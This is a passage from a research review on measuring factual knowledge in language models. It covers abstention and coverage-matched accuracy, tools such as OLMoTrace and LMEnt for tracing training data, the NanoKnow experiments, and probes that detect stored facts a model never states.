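*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers. In the worked example, it is 70% with neutral context, 75% in outcome A and 90% in outcome B. A model can usually raise its output accuracy by answering fewer questions, so comparing accuracy at different coverage can mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this objection to studies that report accuracy only on the questions answered, and compares methods at matched coverage.

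Researchers can add a round in which the model must answer every question and rate its confidence, as the students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study did. They sort the answers from most to least confident, calculate output accuracy for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plot it against coverage. The curve usually slopes downwards because the least certain answers are added last.

Suppose the neutral round shows that half the answers the model had withheld were correct. Keeping 50 of the withheld answers would bring the neutral total to 525 correct out of 750, and keeping 200 would bring it to 600 out of 900.

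| Outcome | Coverage | Accuracy with restored context | Accuracy with neutral context at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 67% | 67% |

In outcome A, the restored context raises accuracy by ten percentage points at the same coverage, so the model must have retrieved more or separated right answers from wrong ones better. In outcome B, the researchers could have got the same result with neutral text by telling the model to answer more often.

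That conclusion about outcome B depends on how many of the withheld answers were correct. If only a fifth were, giving 200 of them would have brought the total to 540 correct answers out of 900, or 60%. The restored context's 67% would then reflect a real improvement in recall as well as a lower threshold for answering. The figures from the round with free abstention are consistent with both cases, so the compulsory round is worth running.

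Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under the plot of error rate against coverage, where a smaller area is better. This is convenient for ranking methods, but two curves with equal areas can cross, so one context might be better for a cautious medical assistant that answers half its questions and the other for a quiz program that answers nearly all of them.

### Finding the learning context in open training data

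Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve different mechanisms from learning planted facts. A second version of the experiment could therefore use real facts and a model with published training data.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that links a model's answer to matching training text within seconds. It covers the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, the largest of which learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

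1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long and contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

The program can search trillions of tokens this quickly because its developers sorted the training text in advance. They treated every position in the training text as the start of a string and put these strings in dictionary order. To find the longest match for part of an answer, the program looks up where that part would fall in the order and checks the entries on either side. The main steps took an average of 4.5 seconds for answers of about 460 tokens.

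When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found documents with the same words. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer or that the answer is true. The model could have learned the fact from other documents that put it differently.

Word-for-word matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing tool did. For the experiment on context, exact search is well suited to checking that an invented name never appeared in training, because such a name has few other forms. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that a real fact never appeared.

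In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) address this problem by labelling every mention of a person, place or organisation in a training set based on English Wikipedia. Their index links "Buffalo" and "the team" to the Buffalo Bills when they refer to the football team, and "Buffalo" to the city when it refers to the city. The index found relevant passages better than text search for 66 to 80% of the subjects they tested.

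They also released 12 models trained on this text, with a record of which passage each model saw at each training step. These models are unusually suitable for testing context reinstatement, because researchers can restore the exact passage a model learned from. But the models are small, with at most a billion parameters, and answered only about 7% of a standard set of questions correctly. They got 66% right on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in training.

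### How close existing studies come

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, come closest to the version with open training data. For each question in two standard sets, they retrieved the 100 most relevant of the 97 million documents used to train the nanochat models, looked for the answer in them, and had another model check that the text really answered the question. This confirmed answers for about two-thirds of the questions. Without any documents, the nanochat models got at most 1.5% of the rest right, which suggests that most of those answers were missing from their training data.

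They then tried to remind the models by putting 200 words from a training document before the question. On questions from Google searches, this raised one model's accuracy from 23% to 49%. But the passage contained the answer, so the model could have read it there instead of recalling it.

One of their controls comes closer to testing memory. They gave the model 200 words from the most relevant training document that did not contain the answer, and accuracy fell from 23% to 19%. Related text from training can therefore make recall worse. But they took the excerpt from a random part of the document, so it did not lead up to the answer as the opening of the Love and Money article does.

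The table compares four studies with the conditions for a full test.

| Study | Known learning text | Restored passage without the answer | Unseen facts | Abstentions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Yes | No, only the request's wording | No | No |
| Calderon and colleagues | Probably Wikipedia | Yes | No | No, left out of the grade |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
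| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of the four meets every condition, but each condition has been met somewhere. *It's All Training*, for example, counted abstentions on held-back subjects. Combining the conditions would require no new method. The easiest first step might be to rerun Gu and colleagues' experiment with passages that stop just before the answer, and to let the model abstain.

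### Facts that a model stores but never produces

Researchers can also look for stored facts without changing the context. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and tested how well the model could rank the right answers above the wrong ones:

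knowledge of a fact = pairs with the right answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

They ranked the answers in several ways. Some used only the model's output, such as how likely it is to produce an answer or to call that answer true. Another used a probe they had trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal state.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The example lists two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them placed the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and using the probe did so in all eight.

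On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best output-based measure. The difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so models vary greatly in how much of their stored knowledge they can express.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every answer the model had produced. Under a stricter definition, the figure was 7.2%. Some of these successes may be luck, especially when the model had produced only a few different answers. Adding a wrong answer that the model had never produced would show how often the probe ranks such an answer first by chance.

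These results suggest that repeating a question will not bring out every stored fact. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21% to 24%, and accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among them. The obvious next experiment is to ask the questions in the 9% again after the restored passage. If the model then gives the right author or manufacturer, and a model that never learned the source does not, the passage has given access to a fact that 1,000 attempts did not produce.

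Repeated sampling can still measure how accessible a fact is, since a model that gives the right answer 900 times in 1,000 has better access to it than one that gives it twice. Sampling the copy of the model that never learned the article can show how many right answers to expect from luck.

### What a failed question shows

A model's failure to answer a question shows only that it did not produce the answer with that wording, in that context and at that reporting threshold. Jang and colleagues' models could fail every time with one wording and succeed almost every time with another. An abstention is even weaker evidence about what the model has stored, because the model may have had the right answer and withheld it.

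Some failures come from strict scoring, for instance when the reference list omits an alternative name for the right answer, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

Other tasks can help show whether a model has stored a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and tested each fact in three ways. For this example, it asked what the cure was, whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and whether a wrong candidate was. The third question is necessary because a model that answers yes to everything would pass the second. A model that accepts the right cure and rejects wrong ones, but can't name the cure, has probably stored something about the fact.

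It is harder to show that a fact is missing. If the ordinary question, the restored passage, a list of options and a probe all fail to recover a fact, the model probably doesn't hold it in any usable form, but a better cue might still recover it. Researchers don't have to infer that the unseen facts are missing, because they know the answers were never in the training text.
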